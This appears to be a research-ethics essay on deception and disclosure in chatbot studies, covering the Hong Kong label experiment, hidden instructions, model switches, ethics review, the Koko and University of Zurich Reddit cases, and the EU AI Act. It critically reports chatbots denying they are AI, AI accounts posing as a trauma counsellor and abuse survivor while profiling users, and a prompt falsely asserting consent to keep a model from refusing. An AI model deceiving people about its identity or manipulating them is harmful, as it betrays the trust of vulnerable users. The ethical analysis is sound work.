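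By Wendler and Miller's test, the worst part of the Hong Kong study is that recruitment promised a chance to talk to a human counsellor. That chance is a potential benefit, and where waits for counselling are long, it could be the reason someone signs up. Participants who expected an AI were also misled, because they thought they had been randomly assigned to it when nobody could have been assigned a human.

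Everyone joined a study in which they might be assigned to an AI, so they had presumably accepted that possibility. This makes the lie less serious than giving an AI to someone who had asked for a human. But participants who expected a human decided how much to confide based on a false belief, and they had less reason to suspect that their messages were going to Microsoft's Azure service, which ran the model.

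The promise of a human counsellor was also easier to avoid than the label, because Keung and So could have recruited people for a study of "text-based emotional support". The label would still have been false for half the participants, but nobody would have joined hoping for a counsellor who didn't exist.

### Authorised deception

In authorised deception, participants agree to be deceived without being told what the deception is. Wendler and Miller suggested telling participants in the consent form that the researchers have intentionally misdescribed or left out certain aspects of the study, and that they need to do so. Participants would also read that an independent ethics panel has found the form accurate about the major risks and benefits, and that the researchers will explain everything at the end.

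People who dislike being deceived can then decline. The wording also makes dishonest recruitment harder, because the panel has to vouch for the form's description of the benefits. The panel couldn't truthfully have done that for the Hong Kong study while recruits hoped for a human counsellor.

Some researchers worry that warning participants that part of a study is untrue will make them suspicious and spoil the results. In 2010 Andrea Martin and Joel Katz found in a pain experiment that this kind of warning, called authorised deception, did not change the size of the placebo effect. The result is encouraging, but a sham painkiller gives participants few clues that it is fake. In a counselling study, warned participants may start checking every reply for signs of a machine. A pilot study could measure this by warning half the participants and asking everyone afterwards whether they thought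 a human or a machine had been replying.

Um objects that the consent is too vague. A participant who agrees to be misled about "certain aspects" of a study might expect a false title rather than a false counsellor. Wendler and Miller reply that participants never know everything about a study. That is true, but researchers can often tell them more without ruining the experiment, and Um suggests two ways to do so.

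One option is to list the possibilities without saying which applies. In a drug trial, researchers can say that a pill may be either the active medicine or a sugar pill. A counselling study could tell everyone that either a human or an AI may reply, and reveal which it was at the end. This is ordinary blinding, and it involves no lie as long as some participants do get a human. It doesn't fully answer Keung and So's question, however. Researchers could ask people to guess who had replied and compare the ratings, but people who enjoyed the conversation might be more likely to guess "human". Their enjoyment would then be influencing their belief, when the experiment was supposed to test whether the belief influences the ratings.

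Um's other suggestion is to name the subject of the deception but not its content. Poker players accept that opponents will bluff about their cards, but not that they will hide an extra card in a sleeve. For a label experiment, the consent form might include this passage:

> Before the chat, we will tell you whether a human or an AI is replying, but what we tell you may be false. In either case, our researchers may read your messages as you send them, and an outside AI company may receive them. We will not mislead you about the risks or anything else. We will tell you who was replying as soon as you have rated the session.

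The consent form's statement about who will read the messages has to cover both a human and a machine replying. Otherwise, a lie about who is replying can also become a lie about where the messages go. By signing the form, participants also agree beforehand to being misled, as the Common Rule requires for an exempt study, though a counselling session might still fail other parts of the rule's definition of a "benign behavioral intervention".

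A warning will make participants trust the label less, so the label will probably affect their ratings less. If the effect disappeared, researchers couldn't tell whether people had no prejudice against AI or hadn't believed the label. They can reduce this problem by asking each participant what they believed, as Keung and So did. Keung and So gave no warning, but they excluded only the people who said they had "definitely" been talking to an AI, so participants with milder doubts stayed in the analysis.

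### Was the deception necessary?

The APA code and section 46.116(f) both require researchers to consider whether they could do the study without deception. Whether they could depends on how precise the research question is. Researchers can learn whether people think less of counselling they believe comes from an AI without deceiving anyone who is asking for help.

Temple University's *Study questions whether chatbots are more judgmental their human counterparts* (2025) describes four experiments by Sezgin Ayabakan and colleagues, published in *MIS Quarterly*, with between 290 and 1,105 participants. Everyone watched a video of a conversation between a patient and an agent offering support. The researchers told one group that the agent was an AI and the other that it was human, and changed nothing else. Participants saw the agent as more judgmental when told it was an AI. In 41 follow-up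 interviews, people said that chatbots lacked the human experience needed to understand them deeply or validate their feelings.

These experiments described the same agent as human to one group and as an AI to another, so at least one group was told something untrue, unless the researchers presented the conversation as fictional. But the falsehood was about somebody else's conversation, so no participant confided in a counsellor who didn't exist. Researchers could avoid even this deception by asking people to imagine that the agent was human.

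The results point in the same direction as those from Hong Kong and come from far more participants. This weakens the case for deceiving people in a live session just to show that the label matters. Some case remains, because people may judge a stranger's counsellor differently from one who has just spent 50 minutes on their own problem. By interviewing people, the researchers also obtained a more specific explanation than perceptual fear.

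A smaller experiment raises the possibility that framing can work even when people don't believe it. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports on *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, by Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban, Emily-Marie Pacheco and Emily Cross. Each of 22 adults talked to two identical chatbots in random order. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. Both chatbots asked about everyday personal topics such as work, health and social life.

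Participants wrote more to Sam, found the conversation more comforting, and rated Sam as more capable of feeling and acting. But they rated D12 as slightly friendlier and used more emotional language with it. They didn't find either one significantly more trustworthy. According to Dolan, most participants suspected that both were chatbots. Laban said that almost everyone knew, and concluded that the framing caused the effect, not any belief that Sam was human.

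If that is right, researchers could study the effect honestly by telling people that Sam is a chatbot playing a research assistant. The experiment didn't test this, because participants were told that Sam was human, and people who doubt such a claim may still behave politely in case it is true. Talking to two chatbots with the same script probably made the deception easier to spot, and 22 people are too few to compare those who believed in Sam with those who didn't. The study gives researchers a good reason to try an honest introduction first, but it is only weak evidence that the result would be the same.

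Researchers could also make both labels true. In one group, a counsellor would read each reply the AI had drafted and decide whether to send it. In the other, the AI would reply alone, with the same delay. Both groups would know how their replies were produced. If the counsellor rarely changed anything, the two groups would get nearly the same text. This would test whether people value a human's involvement, which is slightly different from valuing a human author. It is also closer to the choice a health service would face, since no honest service could offer clients an AI posing as a person.

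Falsely telling participants who is replying in a live session is still the most direct way to measure how that label affects their opinions of their own counselling. For that narrower question, limited deception is defensible with volunteers who aren't in serious distress, have agreed that they may be deceived about who is replying, and can withdraw their data afterwards. It isn't defensible with people looking for treatment, because whether a human is listening may be the main thing they want to know. Prior agreement also can't justify covert field experiments, because the people in them don't know they are in a study.

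## Must participants be told which AI system is being tested?

Participants who know that an AI is replying may still not know which company runs it or what its instructions are. The question of which system is being tested covers the provider, the model and version, the hidden instructions, the experimental condition and the study's sponsor. Researchers can disclose some of these and withhold others, depending on how each affects the participant's risk, privacy or reasons for taking part.

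| Part | Affects risk? | Affects privacy? | Affects choice? | Disclose beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Rarely | Yes, it receives the text | Yes, some people distrust particular companies | Yes |
| Model and version | Sometimes | Rarely, if the provider stays the same | For a few people | Any known difference in risk; the exact name can wait |
| Hidden instructions | Yes, if they make bad advice likelier | Yes, if they draw out or profile personal details | Often | What they could do to the participant; the wording can wait |
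| Experimental condition | Depends on how the conditions differ | Depends on who reads the messages | Sometimes | That there are several, and any risks; the assignment can wait |
| Sponsor | Indirectly, through conflicts of interest | Yes, if it receives data | Yes | Yes |

### Companies behind the study

Naming the company that runs the chatbot may not be enough. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 162 people one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. But an OpenAI program drew the pictures in one task for everyone, GPT-5 graded the finished work, and a Claude model classified each message. Both companies therefore presumably received material from every participant, whichever model they used.

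The chatbot Day, from *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, also used models from two companies. Before each session, Google's Gemini read the participant's whole chat history and wrote a plan, and then Anthropic's Claude wrote the replies. The paper's summary of the consent information names neither company. One participant told Day that her mother had cancer, and someone disclosing that could reasonably want to know which companies would receive it.

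Participants should also know who is funding the study. The Common Rule's list of consent items doesn't include the sponsor, but the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, a code for medical research, requires researchers to disclose funding and possible conflicts of interest. In the AMIE study, Google was helping to test its own chatbot. Some patients may not want to help a company develop a product, even though the company's involvement doesn't by itself make the study more dangerous.

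### Why researchers withhold the name

The main scientific reason for withholding a system's identity is that people's expectations affect how they rate it. Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues tested this effect in an experiment published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. The researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about users' well-being, another that it had no motives, and a third that it was malicious and would try to deceive them. About half of the participants used a chatbot based on GPT-3, and the rest used a version of Weizenbaum's ELIZA.

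Most people accepted the caring and neutral descriptions (88% and 79%), but only 44% believed that the chatbot was manipulative. The statements still affected trust. The supplement to *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023) gives the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| What participants were told | Trustworthiness of GPT-3 | Trustworthiness of ELIZA | GPT-3's mental health advice |
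|---|---|---|---|
| It cares about you | 5.13 | 1.83 | 4.52 |
| It has no motives | 4.59 | 1.88 | 3.65 |
| It is manipulative | 3.81 | 2.02 | 3.58 |

For GPT-3, trust differed by 1.32 points between the caring and manipulative groups, a large effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. The 0.54-point difference between the caring and neutral groups could easily be due to chance, since each group had only about 53 people. The descriptions made no detectable difference to trust in ELIZA, probably because it performed too poorly for any description to help.

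The MIT Media Lab project page, *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, instead reports that people who perceived a caring motive also found the chatbot more trustworthy. This is weaker evidence, because someone who enjoyed the conversation may have concluded afterwards that the chatbot cared. Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids this problem.

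GPT-3 is now very old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment exactly. Morabito and colleagues ran the closest later test, with models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each participant first saw a page giving a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For 108 of the 162 participants, the page described a better or worse model than the one they were about to use. Participants then worked with the actual model on an image, a message to an employer and some humorous acronyms.

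Participants who had read a description of a better model rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before using it, compared with 4.79 among those who had read a description of a worse one. The gap narrowed after they used the model but did not close. The quality of their finished work depended on the model they actually used, and the description had no significant effect on it. This last result is less certain because GPT-5 graded the work, and the human raters who checked its grades agreed only modestly with them and with each other.

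Other experiments suggest that expectations don't always affect ratings, and that a friendlier description can lower trust. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people who believed AI was assisting a computer mouse expected to do better, but neither their performance nor their ratings of the mouse improved. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people who watched a video presenting language models as tools trusted their output more than people who watched one presenting them as companions.

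Researchers have good reason to withhold a model's name until participants have rated it, at least when those ratings are a main result. They have less reason if they are counting factual errors in the model's replies. A company may also want to keep the name of an unreleased model secret, but that protects the company without improving the results.

Morabito and colleagues gave participants a false model name, which is different from withholding the name. They told participants on the consent form that they would be using a language model, and revealed the false descriptions at the end. The page always showed a model from the right family, so it was wrong about the version but not the maker. That seems a minor deception in a study of writing acronyms, but it would be more serious in a health study, where someone who believes she has the best available model may give more weight to its advice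 about a medicine.

### Hidden instructions

A chatbot's instructions can matter more to a participant than its name, because the same model can challenge her or agree with everything she types. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o that was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and not to reveal its instructions. Earlier research had found that such flattery makes people less willing to repair a conflict, so the researchers knew how the chatbot might affect participants' relationships.

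One of four groups saw no banner above the chat, and a second was told only that the chatbot was AI. The third group was warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the fourth was also told that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being. The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations. But they didn't reliably change how much people thought they were in the right, or whether they intended to make amends.

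Disclosing the instructions therefore can't be relied on to protect participants, but the results don't rule out that the warnings had some protective effect. The confidence intervals for how right people felt include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20 standard deviations under the two explicit warnings, which are larger than the 0.15 the researchers had decided in advance would be worth detecting.

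The same result weakens the case for secrecy. If a warning barely changes the chatbot's influence, researchers can include one in the consent form with little effect on their measurements of that influence. They could write that some versions of the chatbot may take the participant's side even when she is wrong. She could then decide whether to discuss a quarrel with her sister or something less important. A warning would interfere more with measurements of trust, since the warnings did lower it.

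Day's hidden instructions changed twice during the study. Until 22 July, the chatbot kept asking about one subject in depth. For the next month it changed the subject readily, and then it went back to asking in depth. Eighteen of the 22 participants experienced both strategies. Neither seems dangerous, though one woman felt "pushed" by the constant questions. Announcing the strategies would have spoiled a study of how people interpret a chatbot's behaviour.

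The researchers revealed the strategies in a 40-minute interview. Participants first went through their own chats for 20 minutes and pointed out whatever they found interesting. They then spent ten minutes reading anonymised excerpts from other people's conversations. The researchers hadn't told them about this stage, although everyone had agreed that others might see their logs. The interviewer waited until after this stage to show them Day's goals, its notes on how to talk to them, its stored memories and a psychological profile of each person. One profile described "deep-seated guilt" and anxiety.

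All 22 participants saw their earlier conversations differently afterwards. One called Day "the mastermind of our conversation", while another compared it to a vacuum cleaner, which people can use without knowing how it works. Revealing the information in stages let the researchers record what participants believed before correcting it, but participants learned about the profile only after giving Day weeks of material for it. The consent form could have disclosed the profiling without revealing either strategy.

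Day's instructions also told it to present itself as human. When one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, it replied that it was not an AI. She already knew from the consent form that it was, and seems to have been teasing. But a lonelier or more confused participant might believe the denial, and researchers couldn't correct that belief until they read the log. A chatbot can decline to answer questions about itself without lying.

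### Two chatbots and a human

Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *PsyProbe*, compared a plain GPT chatbot, a chatbot called PsyProbe and a certified human counsellor. PsyProbe also ran on a GPT model, but it kept a record of the person's problem and looked for gaps to ask about. Each of 27 participants in Korea discussed one personal concern with all three, in random order, in separate sessions of up to 20 minutes.

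| Average rating | GPT | PsyProbe | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness (1–5) | 2.87 | 3.72 | 4.19 |
| Empathy (1–5) | 3.77 | 3.84 | 4.52 |
| Wish to continue (0–2) | 0.33 | 1.19 | 1.59 |

Randomising the order of sessions prevents one system from always benefiting as participants warm up, or suffering as they tire of repeating their story. It doesn't control for their beliefs about who or what is replying. In describing the procedure, Park and colleagues don't state whether participants knew this in each session. If they did, part of the human counsellor's lead in empathy may come from the label, which affected ratings in the Hong Kong experiment. PsyProbe's lead over plain GPT is less open to this objection because both were chatbots, unless participants knew which one the researchers had built.

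The sessions with the human counsellor also raise a privacy question. To score the chatbots automatically, the researchers had GPT and Claude models answer the messages participants had sent to the counsellor, then compared those answers with the counsellor's. A participant may have confided in the counsellor because no AI was involved. Participants in such a study should know beforehand that AI companies may receive what they type, even in the session with a human.

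### When the model changes during a study

After 50 patients had used AMIE, its replies slowed because the research system was short of computing power. Brodeur and colleagues switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a faster model, and report that they expected only minimal loss of performance. Their account of the switch doesn't mention a new ethics review or new consent.

Changing models probably made little difference to privacy, because Google made both models and the hospital still removed identifying details before sending transcripts to the company. But it could have affected safety. The planned pause to check the supervision came after the first ten patients, so it covered only the original model. Neither model had a safety stop, but with only 50 chats each, the upper bound on each model's true rate of stops is about 5.8%. Live supervision limited the danger, but the team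 could have repeated its tests with simulated patients and paused again after the first ten people used Flash.

Slow replies are not an immediate hazard, so the Common Rule's exception for urgent changes wouldn't cover the switch. Whether it needed approval depends on what the ethics board had already approved. If the protocol named Gemini 2.5 Pro, the switch would need an amendment, which the board's chair could probably handle quickly as a minor change. It might not need one if the protocol allowed any model in the Gemini 2.5 family. It is best to agree in advance which substitutions are allowed and which tests a new model must pass.

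Participants need to consent again if a change to the AI system affects something they relied on when they agreed to take part. Examples are a new company receiving their messages, a known increase in harmful replies, or a chatbot that now recommends treatments when it previously only asked questions. A faster model from the same company usually wouldn't require new consent. Each AMIE patient had only one chat, so the team could have updated the consent form for later patients. People in a month-long study should be told about the switch even if the risk is the same, because they may have become attached to the chatbot. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* cites reports of "genuine grief" among users of commercial companions after companies suddenly changed them.

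Providers can also update a model without the research team doing anything. Ibrahim and colleagues guarded against this by using a dated November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The ethics application should include the date, since "GPT-4o" alone could refer to several versions.

### Agreeing not to know

Researchers can often avoid choosing between full disclosure and secrecy. They can name the candidate systems on the consent form, ask participants to agree to blinding, and reveal the assignment afterwards. For a study like Park and colleagues', the form might include this passage:

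> You will have three conversations in random order. One will be with a human counsellor and two will be with different AI chatbots. One chatbot is a standard version of OpenAI's GPT, and the other is a version we designed to ask more questions. We will not tell you which is which until you have rated all three. OpenAI and Anthropic will receive what you type in every conversation, including the one with the counsellor. If you would be uncomfortable with any of the three, please do not take part.

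Nothing in the passage is false, and a participant who objects to one of the companies can refuse before typing anything. The main drawback is that the final sentence requires anyone who would talk to the counsellor but not to a chatbot to decline the whole study, so the sample will lean towards people who are comfortable with AI. That is acceptable in a study of AI counselling, where the alternative is to give such people a chatbot without telling them.

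Blinding may fail if participants recognise a system from its style or ask it what it is. The team can instruct each chatbot to say that it can't discuss its identity until the study ends, and can make the chatbots reply at the same speed. Participants may be worse at telling systems apart than researchers expect. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a study of chatbots that coach people to exercise, some users rated the version designed without empathy as the most empathetic, although the difference was obvious to the researchers. The team should still ask participants to guess which system they used before revealing it. Brodeur and colleagues asked doctors who compared AMIE's plans with those of human clinicians to guess the source. The doctors were right 59% of the time, with a confidence interval from 49% to 69%, so they may have done no better than chance.

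This arrangement can show which chatbot people prefer when they don't know its name, but not how much a name changes their opinion. It is also inadequate when one chatbot is deliberately made worse, for example by making it flatter users, unless the consent form describes that risk to everyone who might be assigned to it.

Someone on the team must be able to check at any time which version each participant was assigned. If a fault emerges in one version during the study, the people who used it need to be told immediately, even if they haven't finished their ratings.

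## Who must approve a study, and what happened when people were not asked?

Whether an ethics board must approve a chatbot study depends on who funds it, where it takes place and what it is about. The same study might need full review in a hospital and none in a start-up.

### Which studies need review

In the United States, the Common Rule applies to research that federal agencies conduct or support, but many universities apply similar standards to all their research. The Food and Drug Administration's separate rules for trials of drugs and medical devices also bind private companies. Some states go further. Maryland, for example, extends the federal standards to all research with people in the state. Where no such rules apply, no general US law requires a company to seek an ethics board's approval before it tries a chatbot on its customers.

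An exempt study is one that the Common Rule covers but releases from most requirements, though people often use the term for studies that the rule doesn't cover at all. Besides benign behavioural interventions, the exempt categories include research that consists only of surveys, interviews or observation of public behaviour, if it meets conditions on privacy or harm. A study that interviews people about chatbots they already use could qualify. If the researcher also gives them a new chatbot to talk to, that is an intervention, and the study has to fit a different category. The US health department recommends that researchers not decide whether their own work is exempt, because they have a conflict of interest.

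A study can also escape review when a company runs the experiment and academics write it up. For one week in 2012, Facebook changed what people saw in their News Feeds to test whether happier or sadder posts affected what they wrote. The experiment involved more than 689,000 users, according to Pursuit's *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded’*. Defenders of the experiment argued that it complied with Facebook's Data Use Policy. Cornell University researchers were co-authors, but the university's ethics board decided that the project was outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

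Other countries require approval for different kinds of studies. Canadian institutions that receive money from the main federal research agencies must review all their research with people, including privately funded work. In Switzerland, the Human Research Act requires a cantonal ethics board to approve research on diseases or on how the human body works. A trial of whether a chatbot relieves depression would probably need this approval. A university's own board usually reviews studies of persuasion or user experience, though some may get no review.

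Nißen, Rüegger and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Health Care Chatbot Personas With Different Social Roles*, reported a study that needed no approval under the rules of ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. In 2017, 251 German-speaking adults tried a fictitious health chatbot that presented itself as an institution, an expert, a peer or the user's own inner voice. The researchers cited the university's compliance guide and gave four reasons:

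- They collected no personal information except age and gender, and other data were anonymous.
- They did not include vulnerable groups.
- The versions differed only in style and design.
- The differences between versions were unlikely to upset anyone, and the scenario avoided socially sensitive topics.

They still obtained informed consent and explained the study's actual purpose at the end.

The exemption seems reasonable, mainly because the chatbot followed a fixed script and participants chose from prepared answers. Nobody could type that they wanted to die, and no model could generate a harmful reply. The listed reasons don't include this, and two of them are weaker. Nißen and colleagues describe screening people for age and native language but not for mental health, so some participants may have been vulnerable. People using the inner-voice version could also upload a photograph of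 themselves, which is personal information if the team kept it. A team whose chatbot runs on a language model should ask an ethics board before using these reasons in its own paper.

### The Koko experiment

Koko is a nonprofit that connects people who want emotional support with other users willing to reply. On the chat platform Discord, a bot asks people what is wrong and passes their answers on anonymously. In January 2023, Koko's co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to give mental health support to about 4,000 people. Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) quotes much of his thread.

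The test had lasted a few days the previous October, according to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*. A helper could write a reply alone or choose "With Koko", and GPT-3 would draft one for the helper to send, edit or discard. The people seeking support never chatted with GPT-3 directly.

The reports give the same number of people, 4,000, but different numbers of messages. Gizmodo reports that users sent 30,000 AI-assisted messages. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* reports that Koko offered AI help on 30,000 posts and that helpers accepted it about half the time, which would mean roughly 15,000 messages.

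The helpers knew about the AI because they had to select it, but it is less clear what the recipients knew. Morris wrote that people rated the AI-assisted messages more highly, but that the messages stopped working once "people" found out that a machine had helped to write them. Many readers concluded that Koko had not told recipients about the AI. Morris later told Gizmodo that "people" meant himself and his team. He said Koko explained the bot when users joined, and each AI-assisted message carried a note that it was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) includes this correction.

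If Morris's account is right, Koko disclosed the bot but may not have made its role clear. Users already knew the Koko bot as the program that asked them questions and delivered their messages, so some may have thought "in collaboration" referred to those tasks. The note didn't mention that the feature was a test. Koko also promised "real people who truly get you" in its Discord introduction, as Edwards reports in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*. Someone who had read that could easily believe another user had written every word.

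Morris said consent rules didn't apply, partly because everyone had to consent when they started using the service. He told Vice that a university study of this kind would have been "exempt" because it added no risk, involved no deception and collected no names, email addresses or other identifiers. He also said that Koko didn't plan to publish the results as a study.

He was probably right that US law did not require Koko to seek review. Edwards and Gizmodo both had to correct articles that overstated the legal duty to obtain consent. His argument about exemption is weaker, because the Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and a team can do that without planning a paper. The exemption for benign interventions covers only adults who have agreed in advance. Koko said on its website that most of its more than two million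 users were adolescents, New Scientist reports, though the ages of the 4,000 are unknown.

Accepting a service's terms does not mean agreeing to an experiment, especially for someone who has come for help. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, told Gizmodo that people seeking mental health support are vulnerable and that anyone testing unproven technology on them should "overly disclose" what they are doing. The ethicist Art Caplan, quoted in *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, thought such hidden use would set back AI in mental health by offending practitioners and potential users.

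The test was also a poor way to find out whether GPT-3 helped, because helpers chose when to use it. They may have used it for easier posts, or the helpers who liked it may have differed from the rest, so the higher ratings could have had another cause. A small randomised study with volunteers who knew about the AI would have produced better evidence and been easier to defend.

Koko removed the feature. After the criticism, Morris wrote that its clinical advisory board would discuss guidelines for future work, including ethics approval.

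### The University of Zurich experiment

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post replies without telling anyone. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments, which earned 137 deltas.

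One account posed as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes others that posed as a male survivor of statutory rape and as a Black man critical of the Black Lives Matter movement. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the forum's moderators to release. The AI claimed a personal, professional or other identity in 657 of them (42.9%).

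Jaidka and Ahmed also report that the system generated 16 possible replies to each post, used a language model to pick the most promising, and posted it after a random delay. For some replies, another model first inferred the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions for this step, in which the researchers told the model that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". Users had done neither, and the researchers presumably included the sentence to stop the model from refusing.

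In April 2024 the researchers asked the ethics board of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences to review four studies, one of which would use AI in online forums. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the board called that study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The forum banned AI-generated comments, so the researchers couldn't comply with the rules without the moderators' permission, which they didn't seek.

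But the advice was not legally binding, and The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) reports that the board could not reject a study. Simon Sharwood of The Register reported that the moderators also claimed the researchers had changed the experiment after the review without going back to the board.

It is unclear who was responsible when the experiment began. The university told Swissinfo, for *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study only afterwards, so responsibility lay with the researchers. But the university's other responses suggest it had some connection to the project. It told the moderators who complained that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. It also defended the project, describing the risks as "minimal" and the insights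 as important, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*.

The researchers argued that they had to keep people unaware because real manipulators don't announce themselves. They thought the subject important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They added that people on the forum ask for opposing arguments, and that a member of the team had checked every comment for harm before posting it.

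The manual check was a weak safeguard because the team evidently approved comments from an invented rape survivor. A reader who had been abused might have confided in that account or taken comfort from it, and checking the wording of the comments would not have protected her from being deceived about who wrote them.

The moderators answered that researchers could study persuasion without experimenting on people who hadn't agreed. OpenAI had done so using a downloaded copy of the forum. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three online experiments in which every participant gave informed consent. Boards at Oxford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the research beforehand.

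The researchers were right that consent would have changed what they measured, because people who have joined a study may argue differently from people on a forum. A downloaded archive would also have changed it, since nobody can award a delta there. But a delta only shows that someone found a reply convincing at the time, and the team could have recruited volunteers for a discussion group after warning them that some members might be AI. The remaining scientific advantage of using the forum seems too small to justify deceiving its members.

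In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst gave conditions for research without consent that closely resemble the APA's for deception, except that she wanted the risks to be no greater than those of daily life. She would also have required the moderators' permission, just as researchers ask a school before studying its pupils. She thought the study probably could not be called low-risk, because it included a false trauma therapist.

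Hurst admitted that she might not have foreseen that persona if she had been on the board. A board can make such oversights less likely by asking for the AI's instructions and sample output, and by listing what the AI may not claim to be.

Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University was more concerned about the forum, whose members might no longer trust that they were arguing with people. A single comment may have done little harm to any one member, but the experiment could still damage the forum for all of them.

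The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Reddit announced formal legal demands and banned the accounts, although Pursuit reports that it had already removed 21 of the 34. The researchers at first defended the study, but later apologised, decided not to publish the results and stopped using the data. The university promised stricter reviews and said its board would coordinate with online communities before such experiments.

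Other researchers can still analyse the released comments. Jaidka and Ahmed describe their analysis as exempt from ethics review because it covers posts by machines and includes no information that identifies people. This exemption is debatable, since the AI tailored some of those posts to details it had inferred about real users. Studies of Reddit also often don't mention ethics review. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of such studies used a term like "institutional review board".

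### What failed in each case

| | Koko | University of Zurich |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review | None | A board advised on the plan, but the researchers didn't follow its main recommendations |
| Consent to an experiment | None beyond joining the service | None |
| Disclosure of AI | A short note on each message, according to Morris | None until the experiment was over |
| False statements | Arguably the promise of "real people" | Invented identities and experiences |
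| Check on messages | The helper could edit or discard each draft | A researcher read each comment |
| Permission from those running the platform | Koko ran the service | Not sought |

Koko's main failures were that it had no review and didn't get specific consent. Its disclosure note was unclear, but that is less serious than inventing life stories, as the Zurich study did. The Zurich study neither asked for consent nor told people about the experiment. An ethics board reviewed it and identified the main problems a year before the public did, but had no power to stop it. The power to refuse might have been enough to prevent the study, provided that the board's decision still applied after the lead researcher left.

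The Zurich researchers were more deceptive than Koko, but Koko's users had more at stake because they came to it when they were struggling, whereas people came to r/ChangeMyView to argue. A board reviewing a test like Koko's should therefore ask for clear consent, even if the AI's role is small and a human approves every message.

### The EU AI Act

A duty to disclose AI can now come from the law as well as from ethics boards. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must receive this information clearly and no later than the start of the interaction.

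This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. In June 2026 the EU approved a revision of the Act called the Digital Omnibus. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, the revision postponed most duties for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027 but kept the August date for the transparency rules in Article 50. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly bought the EU time.

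Article 2 of the Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

The first exclusion would probably cover a label experiment with a purpose-built chatbot, like the one in Hong Kong, if it were run in the EU. The Act would then not forbid telling participants that the chatbot was human, and an ethics board would have to decide whether that was acceptable. The exclusion would be harder to apply to a commercial counselling app, because its developer built it for customers.

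Article 50 might not prevent a repeat of the Zurich experiment. Researchers could argue that they had built the accounts only for science, although posting on a live forum looks very much like real-world use. Koko's test might also fall outside the article, because the helpers knew they were interacting with GPT-3 and the recipients got a message that a human had chosen to send.

Articles 60 and 61 concern tests of high-risk AI in real-world conditions. In the version adopted in 2024, Article 60 covers systems listed in Annex III, such as those that sort emergency calls by urgency. The developer must submit a plan to the national market surveillance authority and get its approval, which in some countries is automatic if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days. The test can normally last up to six months and can be extended once by the same length. Participants can leave at any time without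 giving a reason and ask for their personal data to be deleted immediately.

Article 61 requires participants to give informed consent before the test, after being told its nature and aims, how long it will last, what inconvenience it may cause, and how to ask for the AI's decisions about them to be reversed or ignored. The article has no exception for psychological experiments that depend on hiding the aim. The postponed duties are in a different chapter, so Articles 60 and 61 appear to have applied since August 2026.

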